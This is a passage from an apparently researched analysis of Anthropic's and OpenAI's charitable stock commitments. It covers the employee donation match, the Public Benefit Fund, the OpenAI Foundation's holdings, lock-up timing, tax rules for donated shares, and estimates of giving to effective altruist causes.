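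Even with the double counting, the two amounts total only about $1.2 billion, a small fraction of TechCrunch's $53 billion. Accounting rules may explain the gap. Under US rules, a company generally records an unconditional promise to charity when it makes the promise, at its value at that time, and a conditional one only when the condition is met. If Anthropic treated its matches as unconditional, it may have recorded many of them years ago, when its shares were worth very little. If each match instead depends on the employee delivering the pledged stock, Anthropic has yet to record most of the expense. At $83 a share, 550 million shares would produce a charge of about $46 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

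A charge of that size would make the official profit figure hard to interpret. Many companies also publish an adjusted profit, which leaves out costs their managers consider unrepresentative of the business. BlackRock, the asset manager, did this in 2020 after it gave a stake worth $589 million to its charitable foundation and a donor-advised fund.

There is a reasonable case for treating Anthropic's match the same way. The expense uses no cash. Its size depends on the share price and on when employees transfer their stock, neither of which shows whether the company sells its AI models profitably. New hires also can't get the most expensive terms, so the cost should eventually decline.

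But BlackRock's gift was a single donation, whereas Anthropic's match recurs and is part of how it pays employees. The company advertised the match to recruits, some of whom may have accepted a job or a smaller salary because of it. If Anthropic had offered them cash instead, the cash would clearly have been a business expense. Warren Buffett made a similar argument about stock options in the 1990s, when companies routinely left them out of their reported costs.

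The case for counting the match as an expense is stronger than the case for excluding it, at least for anyone who wants to know what Anthropic's workforce costs. An adjusted profit figure that excludes the match can still help investors compare quarters, provided they also look at the number of new shares. Investors who ignore both the expense and the dilution would miss the cost of tens of billions of dollars in gifts.

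### Why this money is more secure than the founders' pledge

Unlike the founders, employees who pledged stock for the match made a formal commitment under a plan. Anthropic filed the plan's documents with its S-1 and has reserved the shares it expects to owe. The reserve doesn't give charities ownership of those shares, but it shows that the company treats the match as an obligation.

Breaking a pledge would also cost charity far more than the donor gained. If the early employee in the example found a way to cancel, they would recover 50,000 shares, worth $4.15 million before tax, but charity would lose 200,000 shares, worth $16.6 million. A founder who cancels keeps every dollar that charity loses. An employee who cares at all about the causes they meant to support therefore has a much stronger reason to go through with the gift than a founder would.

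The employee programme also depends on many more people than the founders' giving does. If one founder changed their mind, the founders' total would fall by about a seventh. The employee programme has some 2,650 participants, and although early staff with large holdings matter more than others, a great many people would have to change their minds to reduce its total by as much. Anthropic has already recorded an expense for the programme, which is further evidence that it is operating, whereas most of the founders' giving has yet to begin.

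The match does not require employees to choose effective charities, however. Once the stock is in a donor-advised fund, an employee may recommend grants to a malaria charity, an AI safety group, a university or an opera house.

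## Charitable shares the companies control: Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI Foundation

Employees who pledged stock can recommend which charities receive it. Anthropic has placed another 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, in a company-owned entity called the Public Benefit Fund, and will itself decide who benefits from them. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had stock and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Neither organisation has an effective altruist mission, though some of the money could reach causes that effective altruists support.

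### What Anthropic put into the fund

Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October, eight days before it published its S-1. The announcement, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), describes the fund as a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and said its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

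According to Canelakes, the S-1 records the contribution as 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the fully diluted total on 30 June. That implies a total of 16.9 billion shares. By the offering, the total had grown to about 18 billion, so the fund's stake had fallen to about 4.7%.

The baseline for the extra 2% is the $83 offer price, according to a TechCrunch report that Canelakes cites. The first increase would then become possible at 1.5 times that price, or $124.50 a share, though the board may decline to add anything. The shares closed at about $121 on 3 December, 3% below that trigger price. Two per cent of 18 billion shares is 360 million, which would be worth about $45 billion at the trigger price and would bring the whole fund to about $150 billion of stock.

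The later triggers are harder to work out. The second comes at $166 if each trigger adds 50% of the original baseline, or at $186.75 if each is 50% above the previous trigger. The announcement also refers to the company's value, which can rise through sales of new shares even when the share price doesn't. Anthropic has promised more detail about these milestones in the coming months.

Anthropic said it chose an LLC over a charity so that it could switch between different forms of giving. A charity generally can't give money to people who are not in need, but an LLC can, and Anthropic mentioned "direct distributions to specific populations" as a possible use. An LLC can also pay for lobbying, but Anthropic said none of the fund's Anthropic equity will go to lobbying or political giving in any country. The restriction doesn't cover the company's other money, some of which already supports political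 groups.

### How the fund can raise cash

A fund that holds only Anthropic stock has no income to spend. Mowshowitz summarizes the company's dividend policy as "There Will Be No Dividends". Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, expects donations to come from share sales, or perhaps eventually from dividends (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

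The simplest way for the fund to raise money is to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its stock each year, in line with the payout rule for private foundations, it would sell about 42 million shares and raise $3.5 billion at the offer price. Anthropic priced about 23 times that number in its IPO, 980 million shares. To match the Gates Foundation's annual budget of about $9 billion, the fund would need to sell about 13% of its stock in the first year.

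The fund could also give shares directly to charities and let the charities sell them. Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only when the shares reach a public charity, not when it puts them into its own LLC. The fund could borrow against the stock too, but that is risky when the share price is so volatile.

Because Anthropic owns the fund, the fund's sale of Anthropic shares works much like the company selling new stock. Accounting rules normally treat shares held by a company's own subsidiary as not outstanding. When the fund sells them, existing holders are diluted and the cash goes to an entity that Anthropic controls. A dividend on the fund's shares would only move Anthropic's money from one of its accounts to another. The 5% commitment is therefore best understood as a promise to issue stock over time and spend the proceeds on public purposes.

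### Who decides, and what critics have said

Anthropic has not announced who will run the fund, who will receive its money or when it will start paying out. The company's board has ultimate authority, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of its members. Anthropic explains in its S-1 that the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. This gives the directors legal room either to make large gifts or to hold back. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so would-be recipients cannot.

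A charity's assets are better protected than an LLC's. A charity's directors must use its assets for charitable purposes, and a state attorney general can sue them if they don't. The sole owner of an LLC can normally take assets back out unless the LLC's rules prevent it. Anthropic could write such rules to protect its commitment from a bad year or a change of management, but it has not yet published any.

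A few clues suggest where the fund's money might go. Anthropic's main example of a use for the fund was helping workers displaced by AI, a subject to which it had already committed $200 million. In May, Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press that she expected the company's success to bring more money for disease research and to help people around the world share in AI's benefits. Canelakes also reports that Anthropic pledged $50 million in November for Bay Area nonprofits, through a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the social services charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme. That money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund, but it is the sort of local giving that many large companies do and that very few effective altruists would rank highly.

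Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund. His organisation advises foundations and, despite its name, is not part of the effective altruism movement. Buchanan wants Anthropic to support existing nonprofits that work well, and warned it against the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors who assumed that business success had taught them how to give. He told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the plan was hard to discuss "because it's all so abstract."

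Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, was harsher, accusing Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public approval while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, considers the announcement more a statement of future intentions than a present act. He also said that payments outside traditional charity raise the question of how the public benefits. Katherina Rosqueta, who directs the University of Pennsylvania's Center for High Impact Philanthropy, noted that an LLC has more freedom than a foundation in how it uses its resources.

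Pollard and Grantham-Philips report no reply from Anthropic to these criticisms except its promise to publish more about the fund's structure and governance. Marcus wrote before the S-1 gave the number of shares, so the complaint about disclosure is now somewhat weaker, but the complaint about control still stands. Flexibility could be valuable if AI caused sudden mass unemployment, because a fund that can pay people directly could act faster than one that must work through charities. But Anthropic could have appointed independent trustees or set a minimum annual payout while keeping most of that flexibility.

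### Checking the 20% claim

When Anthropic announced the fund, it said roughly 20% of its shares would go to the "public good", not counting any later additions. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report the total without a breakdown. The known commitments are the fund, the founders' pledge of 80% of their stock, and the employees' pledges with the company match.

| Commitment | Shares (millions) | Share of the June total | Share of the total at the offering |
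| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Founders' pledge | 1,348 | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Employees' pledges and match | about 800 | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Total | about 2,995 | 17.7% | 16.6% |

The June total is the fairer comparison because Anthropic made the claim before it sold new shares in the IPO. On that basis, the known commitments fall 2.3 percentage points short of the claim, or about 390 million shares, worth $32 billion at the offer price.

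Several things could explain it. Anthropic may have rounded up, or counted stock that it and its employees had already given to charity, or included employee pledges it expects. Benjamin Mann, an early employee whom the S-1 does not list as a co-founder, could account for about one percentage point if he owns as much as a typical founder and has made the same promise, but neither is publicly known. The company may also have used a smaller total than the fully diluted share count, which includes options and other rights that have not yet become stock. The same 2,995 million shares would be about 20% of 15 billion.

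The claim's arithmetic is therefore roughly right, but charities may not receive all of these shares, because the founders can revoke their pledges and the company controls the fund. Only the employees' pledges and match, little more than a quarter of the shares in the table, appear to be legally committed to charity.

The same caution applies to TechCrunch's widely repeated estimate that Anthropic's commitments could be worth $156 billion. The estimate leaves out the founders and uses a price of about $95 a share. About $80 billion of it, more than half, is the Public Benefit Fund.

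### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a business under it. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation controls the company through its power to appoint and remove directors. But when the restructuring took effect, almost the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

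The New York Times obtained the foundation's first tax filing since then and reported on it on 1 December. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the article at length. The foundation started 2025 with $14 million and ended it with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity, plus rights to further shares worth about $26.8 billion. It now has more net assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation.

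OpenAI said in October 2025 that the foundation held about 26% of the company, plus a warrant for more shares that pays out if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. A 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion at OpenAI's June valuation of $852 billion, and $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion it now hopes for. Both figures are probably too high, because OpenAI has sold new shares to investors since October 2025. Each percentage point lost would cost the foundation $12.5 billion at the higher valuation.

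The foundation can't easily sell much of its OpenAI shares until OpenAI lists, which the company now expects to happen in 2027. The foundation also has no legal minimum for its grants, because the 5% payout rule covers private foundations and it is not one. A 5% payout would be more than $8 billion a year.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has funded

The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That was 0.025% of its assets at the end of the year, though the comparison is a little unfair because the foundation received its current stake only in late October. Its giving has sped up since. According to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a brief item on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars.

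When it restructured, OpenAI promised far more. It said the foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to technical work on "AI resilience", but gave no deadline. At $1 billion every eight months, the foundation would take almost 17 years to approve $25 billion in grants.

The OpenAI Foundation now lists three initial programmes: life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. The science programme began in April with grants for research on Alzheimer's disease. In September it added more than $125 million for open scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). One grantee, OpenADMET, will produce data to test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. Such predictions could reduce the number of drugs that fail in trials. The argument for such grants is that a dataset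 can help every researcher in a field, so no single laboratory has enough reason to pay for it.

Much of the other money goes to American communities. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $307,000. The recipients include arts organisations, local newsrooms, and groups that help people find housing or claim disability benefits. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients don't have to use OpenAI's products. The foundation has also formed a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities around the world use AI in public services.

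### Donations by OpenAI's employees

Far less is known about what OpenAI's staff can give. The company has not published any standing terms for donating stock, and it is not known to match such gifts. While OpenAI is private, employees generally need its consent to transfer shares to a charity. After a listing and a lock-up, they could donate stock like any other shareholder.

Without a match, a gift of OpenAI stock provides charity with a quarter as much money as an equal gift from an early Anthropic employee. OpenAI staff would also decide whether to give after they became rich, when it is easier to find other uses for the money. They may still give generously, but there is no public number to justify including their donations in a forecast.

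### Why neither pool is effective altruist money

Anthropic's fund is meant to spread the gains from AI and help people AI harms, and the OpenAI Foundation's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Neither aim requires spending each dollar where it does the most good. Payments to American workers who lose their jobs could serve Anthropic's purpose very well, and the OpenAI Foundation supports local arts and journalism, but an effective altruist donor would probably choose malaria prevention over either.

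The OpenAI Foundation does overlap with effective altruism, however. Jacob Trefethen, who helps to run its science grants, used to lead work on health research at Open Philanthropy. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board in September. He once led alignment work at OpenAI and was among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The foundation's AI resilience programme funds technical work to reduce AI's risks, some of which AI safety donors might otherwise pay for. These connections make the foundation more likely to fund some of the same projects as effective altruist donors, but Christiano is one of several directors and Trefethen helps to run only one programme.

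A forecast of effective altruist money should therefore count both pools as zero at first, then add specific grants as they appear. Even a small share of either pool could matter if it went to effective altruist causes. One per cent of the Public Benefit Fund was worth about $700 million at the offer price, as much as Open Philanthropy recommended in a typical year before the AI boom. One per cent of the OpenAI Foundation's reported assets is $1.7 billion.

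## From pledged shares to money a charity can spend

A share that an Anthropic employee pledged in 2023 will probably not pay for anything at a working charity before 2027. The employee must earn the share, wait for the lock-up to end and transfer it to a charity or a donor-advised fund, which then has to sell it. If the share goes to a donor-advised fund, the money from the sale stays there until the employee recommends a grant.

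| Step | Who decides | How long it can take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vesting | Anthropic, through the terms of the stock grant | Typically about four years of work |
| Lock-up | Anthropic and the underwriting banks | Up to 180 days for most holders, 365 for founders |
| Transfer | The employee, within the terms of the pledge | Days or weeks once transfers are allowed |
| Sale | The charity or the donor-advised fund's sponsor | Often days, with no legal deadline |
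| Grant | The employee recommends and the sponsor approves | Days to decades |

Employees earn stock by staying at the company, a process called vesting. Those who leave early usually lose the unvested part and so cannot donate it. Staff may hold shares, stock options or restricted stock units. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share later, and an option is a right to buy one at a fixed price, which the employee must pay before there is a share to give. Aspiriant's *Planning for What's Next at Anthropic*, a wealth manager's guide for Anthropic employees, warns that each type can have different tax consequences and timelines.

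### The lock-up schedule

Lock-ups and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion Anthropic shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The total includes shares that holders could still acquire through options, stock units and convertible notes. The prospectus describes a staged release, and the table combines those stages with the final deadlines that Canelakes reports.

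| Release date | Shares that holders may sell |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion |
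| After first-quarter results, or by about 17 May 2027 | The rest of most holders' shares |
| Around mid-May 2027 | Part of the founders' shares |
| After third-quarter results, or by about 18 November 2027 | The rest of the founders' shares |

The four releases with fixed dates from December to February total 1.3 billion shares, only about 8% of the stock under lock-up. They include Class N shares, which Anthropic says are held mainly by strategic business partners. The 303 million shares due for release on 15 December were worth about $37 billion at the 3 December close of about $121, but many of them may belong to companies and investors that have pledged nothing.

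The results probably won't bring the final dates forward by much. US companies normally have to file first-quarter results by mid-May and third-quarter results by mid-November, so an early release would save most holders a few weeks at best. Anthropic's annual report is due at the end of March, so the 1.7 billion shares should become available by early April.

Securities law can delay a sale that the lock-up permits. Companies can issue stock to employees under Rule 701, an exemption for employee share plans. Holders of this stock must wait until 90 days after the prospectus to sell under that rule, according to *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, the law firm Cooley's model text for a prospectus. For Anthropic that would be 16 February 2027, though some employees can sell sooner under other rules.

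A further limit generally prevents each founder or other insider from selling, in any three months, more than 1% of the outstanding shares of the class or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is higher. One per cent of the Class A stock is about 77 million shares, while each founder has pledged roughly 190 million. A charity that receives shares from an insider can be subject to the same limit for a time. Heavy trading in Anthropic stock should keep the limit from restricting sales much.

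### Gifts during the lock-up

The lock-up appears to restrict gifts as well as sales. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Lock-ups often allow a gift to charity if the recipient accepts the same restrictions, but this doesn't get cash to the charity any sooner. It can also reduce the donor's tax deduction, because an appraiser may value the restricted shares below the market price.

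Anthropic shares that donor-advised funds already own are probably locked up too. Private companies usually make anyone who receives their stock accept the lock-up that bound the previous owner, and MarketWatch lists no separate release date for charitable accounts. So the donor-advised funds that received 4.6 million shares from Dario Amodei may not be able to sell them until 2027 either.

The public will find out quickly about some gifts. Since 2023 the SEC has required directors and senior officers of listed companies to report gifts of stock within two business days. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors, so their filings will show when either donates shares, but not necessarily which charities eventually benefit.

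### Share sales before the listing

Before the IPO, employees could turn stock into cash mainly through tender offers, in which a company arranges for investors to buy shares from its staff at a set price. In February 2026 Anthropic was planning one at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Each employee could reportedly sell up to $10 million of stock. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out a total of $14 billion by June, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

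Very little of this went to charity. In Anthropic's spring sale, employees' donor-advised funds sold only about $250 million of stock. The employees wanted the funds to sell more, but either Anthropic or the funds' sponsor capped the amount. Even so, that would cover more than a third of what Open Philanthropy recommended in grants in a typical year before the AI boom.

Lewars (2026) reports in *Most donors get risk wrong* that investors could not buy as much stock as they wanted because many employees kept their shares. Holding has paid off so far. The stock that the donor-advised funds sold for $250 million would have been worth roughly $1.4 billion at the 3 December close.

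The founders could also sell shares in the IPO, and each sold exactly 3,378,378, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). That number is $250 million divided by $74, the midpoint of the marketed price range, so each founder probably set out to raise $250 million. Each received $280 million because the final price was higher. They have not said whether any of the money is for charity.

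### How US tax law treats donated shares

Donors who give shares to a charity avoid the capital gains tax they would owe if they sold them at a profit, and the charity can sell the shares tax-free. Donors who have owned listed shares for more than a year can also deduct the shares' full market value from their taxable income. For shares held for a year or less, the deduction is generally limited to what the donor paid.

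The Internal Revenue Service explains these rules in Publication 526, its guide to charitable contributions. The annual limit on the deduction is a percentage of the donor's adjusted gross income, which is roughly total income before most deductions. The percentage depends on the gift and the recipient.

| Type of gift | Public charity or donor-advised fund | Private foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
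| Cash | 60% of income | 30% of income |
| Listed shares held for more than a year | 30% of income | 20% of income |

Donors can carry any excess deduction forward for up to five years. The listing made private foundations more attractive to Anthropic shareholders, because people who give unlisted shares to a typical foundation can deduct only what they paid for them. Before the listing, a founder who paid a fraction of a cent per share could have deducted almost nothing.

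The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in 2025, slightly reduced the tax savings from large gifts starting on 1 January 2026. Donors can now deduct only the portion of their gifts that exceeds 0.5% of their income. People in the top 37% tax bracket save 35 cents for each dollar they deduct, down from 37 cents. The deduction limits in the table still apply. Companies can now deduct only the portion of their gifts that exceeds 1% of their taxable income, up to a ceiling of 10%, which reduces the tax benefit of Anthropic's match.

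Suppose an early employee has $3 million of other income in 2027 and owns 10,000 shares that cost $3 each. The shares are worth the offer price of $83, so the gain is $80 a share, or $800,000. The top federal rate on such a gain is 23.8%.

| | Sell, then give the cash | Give the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the shares | $830,000 | $830,000 |
| Capital gains tax | $190,400 | $0 |
| Amount the charity receives | $639,600 | $830,000 |
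| Deduction after the 0.5% floor | $620,600 | $815,000 |
| Income tax saved at 35% | $217,210 | $285,250 |

Giving the shares provides the charity with 30% more money and saves the employee about $68,000 more in income tax. California taxes capital gains at up to 13.3%, which would widen the gap. The advantage is much smaller for newly delivered stock units, because their value counts as wages on the day the employee receives them and only a later rise in the price is a capital gain.

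The employee could have sold the shares instead and kept $639,600 after federal tax. Donating them saves the employee $285,250 in tax through the deduction, so the gift costs the employee about $354,000. If the employee qualifies for the 3-for-1 match, charity receives $3.32 million, or more than $9 for every dollar the employee gives up.

The deduction matters much less to the founders, because their pledges are large compared with their income. A founder whose only 2026 income was the $280 million from the IPO could deduct at most $84 million in donated stock that year. A founder would need about $53 billion of income over six years to deduct all of a $16 billion gift to public charities.

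Founders avoid a large capital gains tax bill by giving shares away instead of selling them. At the federal rate, selling $16 billion of stock that cost almost nothing would incur about $3.8 billion in tax. But a founder who keeps the shares owes no capital gains tax either, and under current law, gains on shares held until death are never subject to income tax. The tax rules therefore give founders a strong reason to donate stock they would otherwise sell, but little reason to do so soon.

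Employees have more reason to act before the end of the year. Those who sold stock in the spring or on the first day of trading will have unusually high incomes in 2026 and can offset part of that income with gifts they complete by 31 December. If the 15 December release allows gifts as well as sales, they will have about two weeks to give.

### Donor-advised funds and private foundations

The sponsor of a donor-advised fund, a public charity, legally owns the fund's assets. The employee can recommend how to invest the money and where to send it. Sponsors nearly always follow recommendations to give to qualifying charities, but they make the final decision.

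That control includes the sale of the shares. In December 2017 Emily and Malcolm Fairbairn, who ran a hedge fund, gave 1.93 million shares of Energous, a small technology company, to Fidelity Charitable, one of the largest sponsors. Fidelity Charitable sold all of them within hours. The couple sued, arguing that it had broken a promise to sell gradually and had driven down the price, but a federal court ruled for Fidelity Charitable in 2021. An Anthropic employee who wants a gradual sale should agree on the terms in writing before the transfer.

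Donor-advised funds pay out a good deal, though the law sets no minimum. National Philanthropic Trust, which sponsors such funds, calculated that they granted about $55 billion in 2023, or 23.9% of their assets at the end of the previous year. An account that paid out at that rate and received no new gifts or investment returns would be half empty in about two and a half years.

Critics object that the average hides idle accounts. *Analysis of Donor Advised Funds from a Community Foundation Perspective* (Williams and Kienker, 2021) found that 35% of the Michigan accounts it studied made no grants in 2020. The national figure also counts transfers from one donor-advised fund to another, which bring no money to working charities. In 2021 Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would have made most donors choose between an immediate deduction and keeping money in an account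 for more than 15 years, but Congress did not pass it.

Sponsors reply that some donors save for several years to make a large gift, and that money in an account can go only to charity. Both sides have a point, because a few accounts that give heavily can produce a high average while many others give nothing. National averages are a weak guide to how Anthropic's employees will give, because many of them will receive enough money at once for several years of giving, and few have experience choosing grants on that scale.

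A private foundation gives the donor more control than a donor-advised fund, since the donor and their family can sit on its board and decide when to sell its shares. But the foundation must follow the 5% payout rule on its investment assets and list its grants in public tax filings. A donor-advised fund's sponsor publishes its grants without saying which account paid for them, so outsiders will find it harder to trace gifts that Anthropic employees make through these funds.

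The 5% rule lets foundations give slowly. A foundation with $16 billion would have to distribute about $800 million a year, and it could last indefinitely if its investments earned more than 5%. Foundations have until the end of the following year to meet each year's requirement, so one set up in November 2027 could wait until the end of 2029 to pay out its first full year's 5%. Reasonable administrative costs and gifts to donor-advised funds count towards the 5%, so a foundation that follows the rule may send less than that to working charities.

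### The risk of a lower share price

Until someone sells the donated shares, the charities bear the risk that the price will fall. TechCrunch estimated Anthropic's charitable commitments at $156 billion. Canelakes recalculated that estimate as $136 billion at the offer price and $144 billion at the 23 November closing price. At the 3 December closing price, it would be about $199 billion.

A single stock is risky even when the company looks successful. Lewars, who advises large donors and runs a fund that seeks their money, cites research by Hendrik Bessembinder on about 26,000 US stocks since 1926. Most returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt, and about 4% of companies produced the market's entire net gain. Many of the failures were far smaller than Anthropic, so the figures overstate its chance of collapse. Even so, a donor who has promised a charity a fixed sum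 should not assume that the stock will cover it.

Lewars recommends that donors diversify when they can, even though they may end up with less to give. Most Anthropic employees cannot diversify yet. Lock-ups usually also forbid hedges, such as contracts that pay out if the share price falls.

Many holders could also sell at the same time. By 2 February the number of tradable shares will have risen from 1.13 billion to as many as 2.75 billion, and the next release could add another 1.7 billion. Michael Kramer, an investor who wrote the MarketWatch analysis, expects this supply to hold down the price over the next year if holders sell. The stock has risen by more than a third since that warning, but the December and later releases are still to come.

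Past listings suggest that share prices fall modestly when lock-ups expire. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Field and Hanka, 2001) examined 1,948 lock-ups and found that prices fell about 1.5% more than expected in the three days around expiry. Investors know the dates in advance, so the price may already reflect part of the effect. Anthropic's staged releases should also spread the selling over a longer period than a single expiry date would. But no company in the study was nearly as large as Anthropic, so a bigger fall is possible.

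Charitable sales alone are unlikely to overwhelm the market. Employees' pledges and the match total about 800 million shares, fewer than the 857 million traded on Anthropic's first day. The greater danger to charities is that business partners, early investors and employees will sell their own, much larger holdings before the donor-advised funds can sell.

### When large grants could begin

Some grants can start now, using money from the spring share sale and any shares that employees could donate on the first day of trading. The releases between 15 December and early April could add hundreds of millions of dollars, or more if they include a large part of the pledged stock. Most employees should be able to move the rest by 17 May 2027. If transfers and sales take a few weeks, and donors take longer to choose recipients, grants worth billions of dollars a year could begin between June and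 September 2027.

The founders will probably take longer. They can transfer some shares around mid-May and the rest by 18 November 2027. Many of those shares may go first to foundations or donor-advised funds, so the founders' largest grants to working charities are unlikely before 2028. OpenAI's employees will probably have to wait until late 2027 or early 2028 to donate listed stock.

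## How much could reach effective altruist causes

At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic's founders and employees could plausibly send between $25 billion and $97 billion to effective altruist causes over the next decade. The range is wide because nobody knows how much the founders will give away, or which causes they and the employees will choose. News outlets usually cite other totals, such as $37 billion a year or $156 billion, which cover different pools of money and count gifts to every kind of cause.

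### What the published totals count

*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) was the viral essay behind both August articles. Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools at May 2026 valuations. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of a company worth $850 billion came to about $220 billion. Anthropic's founders, who were assumed to own 13% of a company worth $900 billion, had promised about $90 billion. Employees' donor-advised funds added $60 billion, a figure Ransohoff scaled up from someone else's estimate of $20–40 billion at a lower valuation. The total was $370 billion, and giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion a year.

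The 10% is an assumption about how fast donors would like to spend. Ransohoff considers it conservative, because foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets each year and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. Ransohoff calls the result "target annual spend" and warns that donors may spend far less if they can't find projects they like. The essay's upper figure of about $100 billion a year assumes both companies double in value and donors raise their target to 15%.

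Later figures show that Ransohoff counted too many Anthropic shares. The founders own about 10% of the company, and at a $900 billion valuation the employees' pledges and match would have been worth about $43 billion. The two pools total about $114 billion on the newer share counts, compared with Ransohoff's $150 billion. The share price has since risen, and at $83 the same shares are worth about $178 billion.

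The bigger problem for a forecast of effective altruist giving is that nearly 60% of the $370 billion belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which has no effective altruist mission. The essay doesn't estimate what portion would go to the movement's causes. It illustrates $50 billion a year with the budgets of five organisations, of which only Coefficient Giving and GiveWell are clearly part of the movement. If the August outlets took their "tens of billions" from this essay, they presented a figure for all AI-linked philanthropy as a figure for effective altruist giving.

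Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, discussed the essay's numbers at a public event in July, which Asterisk published as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger thought $400 billion in assets and a 10% spending rate were both reasonable, but that the range of outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggests. Reich pointed out that even wealthy people have historically given away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year. That probably understates the giving, because Reich's rate seems to describe whole fortunes, while Ransohoff's applies to money already meant for charity. Giving could also be higher because, as Reich noted, donors who think AI will bring material abundance within 10 or 20 years should want to spend before then.

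As Canelakes notes, TechCrunch's $156 billion figure leaves out the founders. It overlaps with Ransohoff's total only in the employees' money. Subtracting the Public Benefit Fund leaves about $76 billion, or $66 billion at the offer price, which the employees can give to almost any charity.

Other estimates try to work out how much of the gross wealth could reach a particular cause. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models how $311 billion of AI wealth could provide $6.84 billion a year for AI safety, strictly defined, after accounting for when holders can sell, how much they move into charitable vehicles, how fast those vehicles pay out and what they fund. According to the write-up, using Ransohoff's figure for employees would raise the starting total to $360 billion, close to the essay's, but this agreement doesn't validate the annual result. The model's main result includes only the OpenAI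 Foundation and Anthropic's founders, so it leaves out the employees, whose pledges are the most secure.

In March 2026, an adviser to AI safety donors guessed that about 10% of Anthropic's value would go to longtermist philanthropy, meaning work to protect the long-run future, which in practice is mostly AI safety. That would be $100 billion if the company were worth $1 trillion. The adviser stressed that these were very quick guesses. A more detailed version, from after Anthropic's last private funding round, reached 7% for AI safety alone:

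- Founders own 10% of the company, and 17% of that goes to good AI safety work, for 1.7% of the company.
- Staff own 24%, and 14% of that goes to such work, for 3.4%.
- Investors own 66%. AI safety philanthropists hold 5% of that and spend 70% of their part well, for 2.3%.

The sum is 7.4%, rounded down to 7% in the guess. At $1.5 trillion, 7% would be $105 billion. That figure covers only one cause, but it is more than the high case below.

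The staff figure explains much of the difference. The guess was based on staff having pledged 65% of their 24%, or almost 16% of the company. Known pledges come to about 4.4% of the company, including the company match. If the same share of pledged stock, about 22%, goes to good AI safety work, staff would supply $14 billion at the offer price rather than $50 billion. The founders would supply about $24 billion, for a total of $38 billion before any gifts from investors.

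| Estimate | Whose money it counts | Causes it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ransohoff: $370 billion, or $37 billion a year | OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and employees | All |
| TechCrunch: $156 billion | Public Benefit Fund, Anthropic's employees and match | All |
| *AI safety philanthropic capital*: $6.84 billion a year | OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders | AI safety |
| Donation adviser: 7% of Anthropic | Anthropic's founders, staff and investors | AI safety |

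### A low case and a high case

An estimate of effective altruist giving needs four inputs for each group of donors:

shares × price × fraction given away × fraction going to effective altruist causes

Dividing the result by the number of years of spending gives an annual figure. "Effective altruist causes" here means the work that the movement's grantmakers fund, mainly cost-effective global health, animal welfare, AI safety and preventing other catastrophes. A founder's donation for bed nets therefore counts, whatever the founder thinks of the label.

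Only the first two inputs come from filings and market prices, and even the employees' share count is partly an estimate. The fractions in the next table are assumptions, and the table leaves out the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation.

| At $83 a share | Low case | High case |
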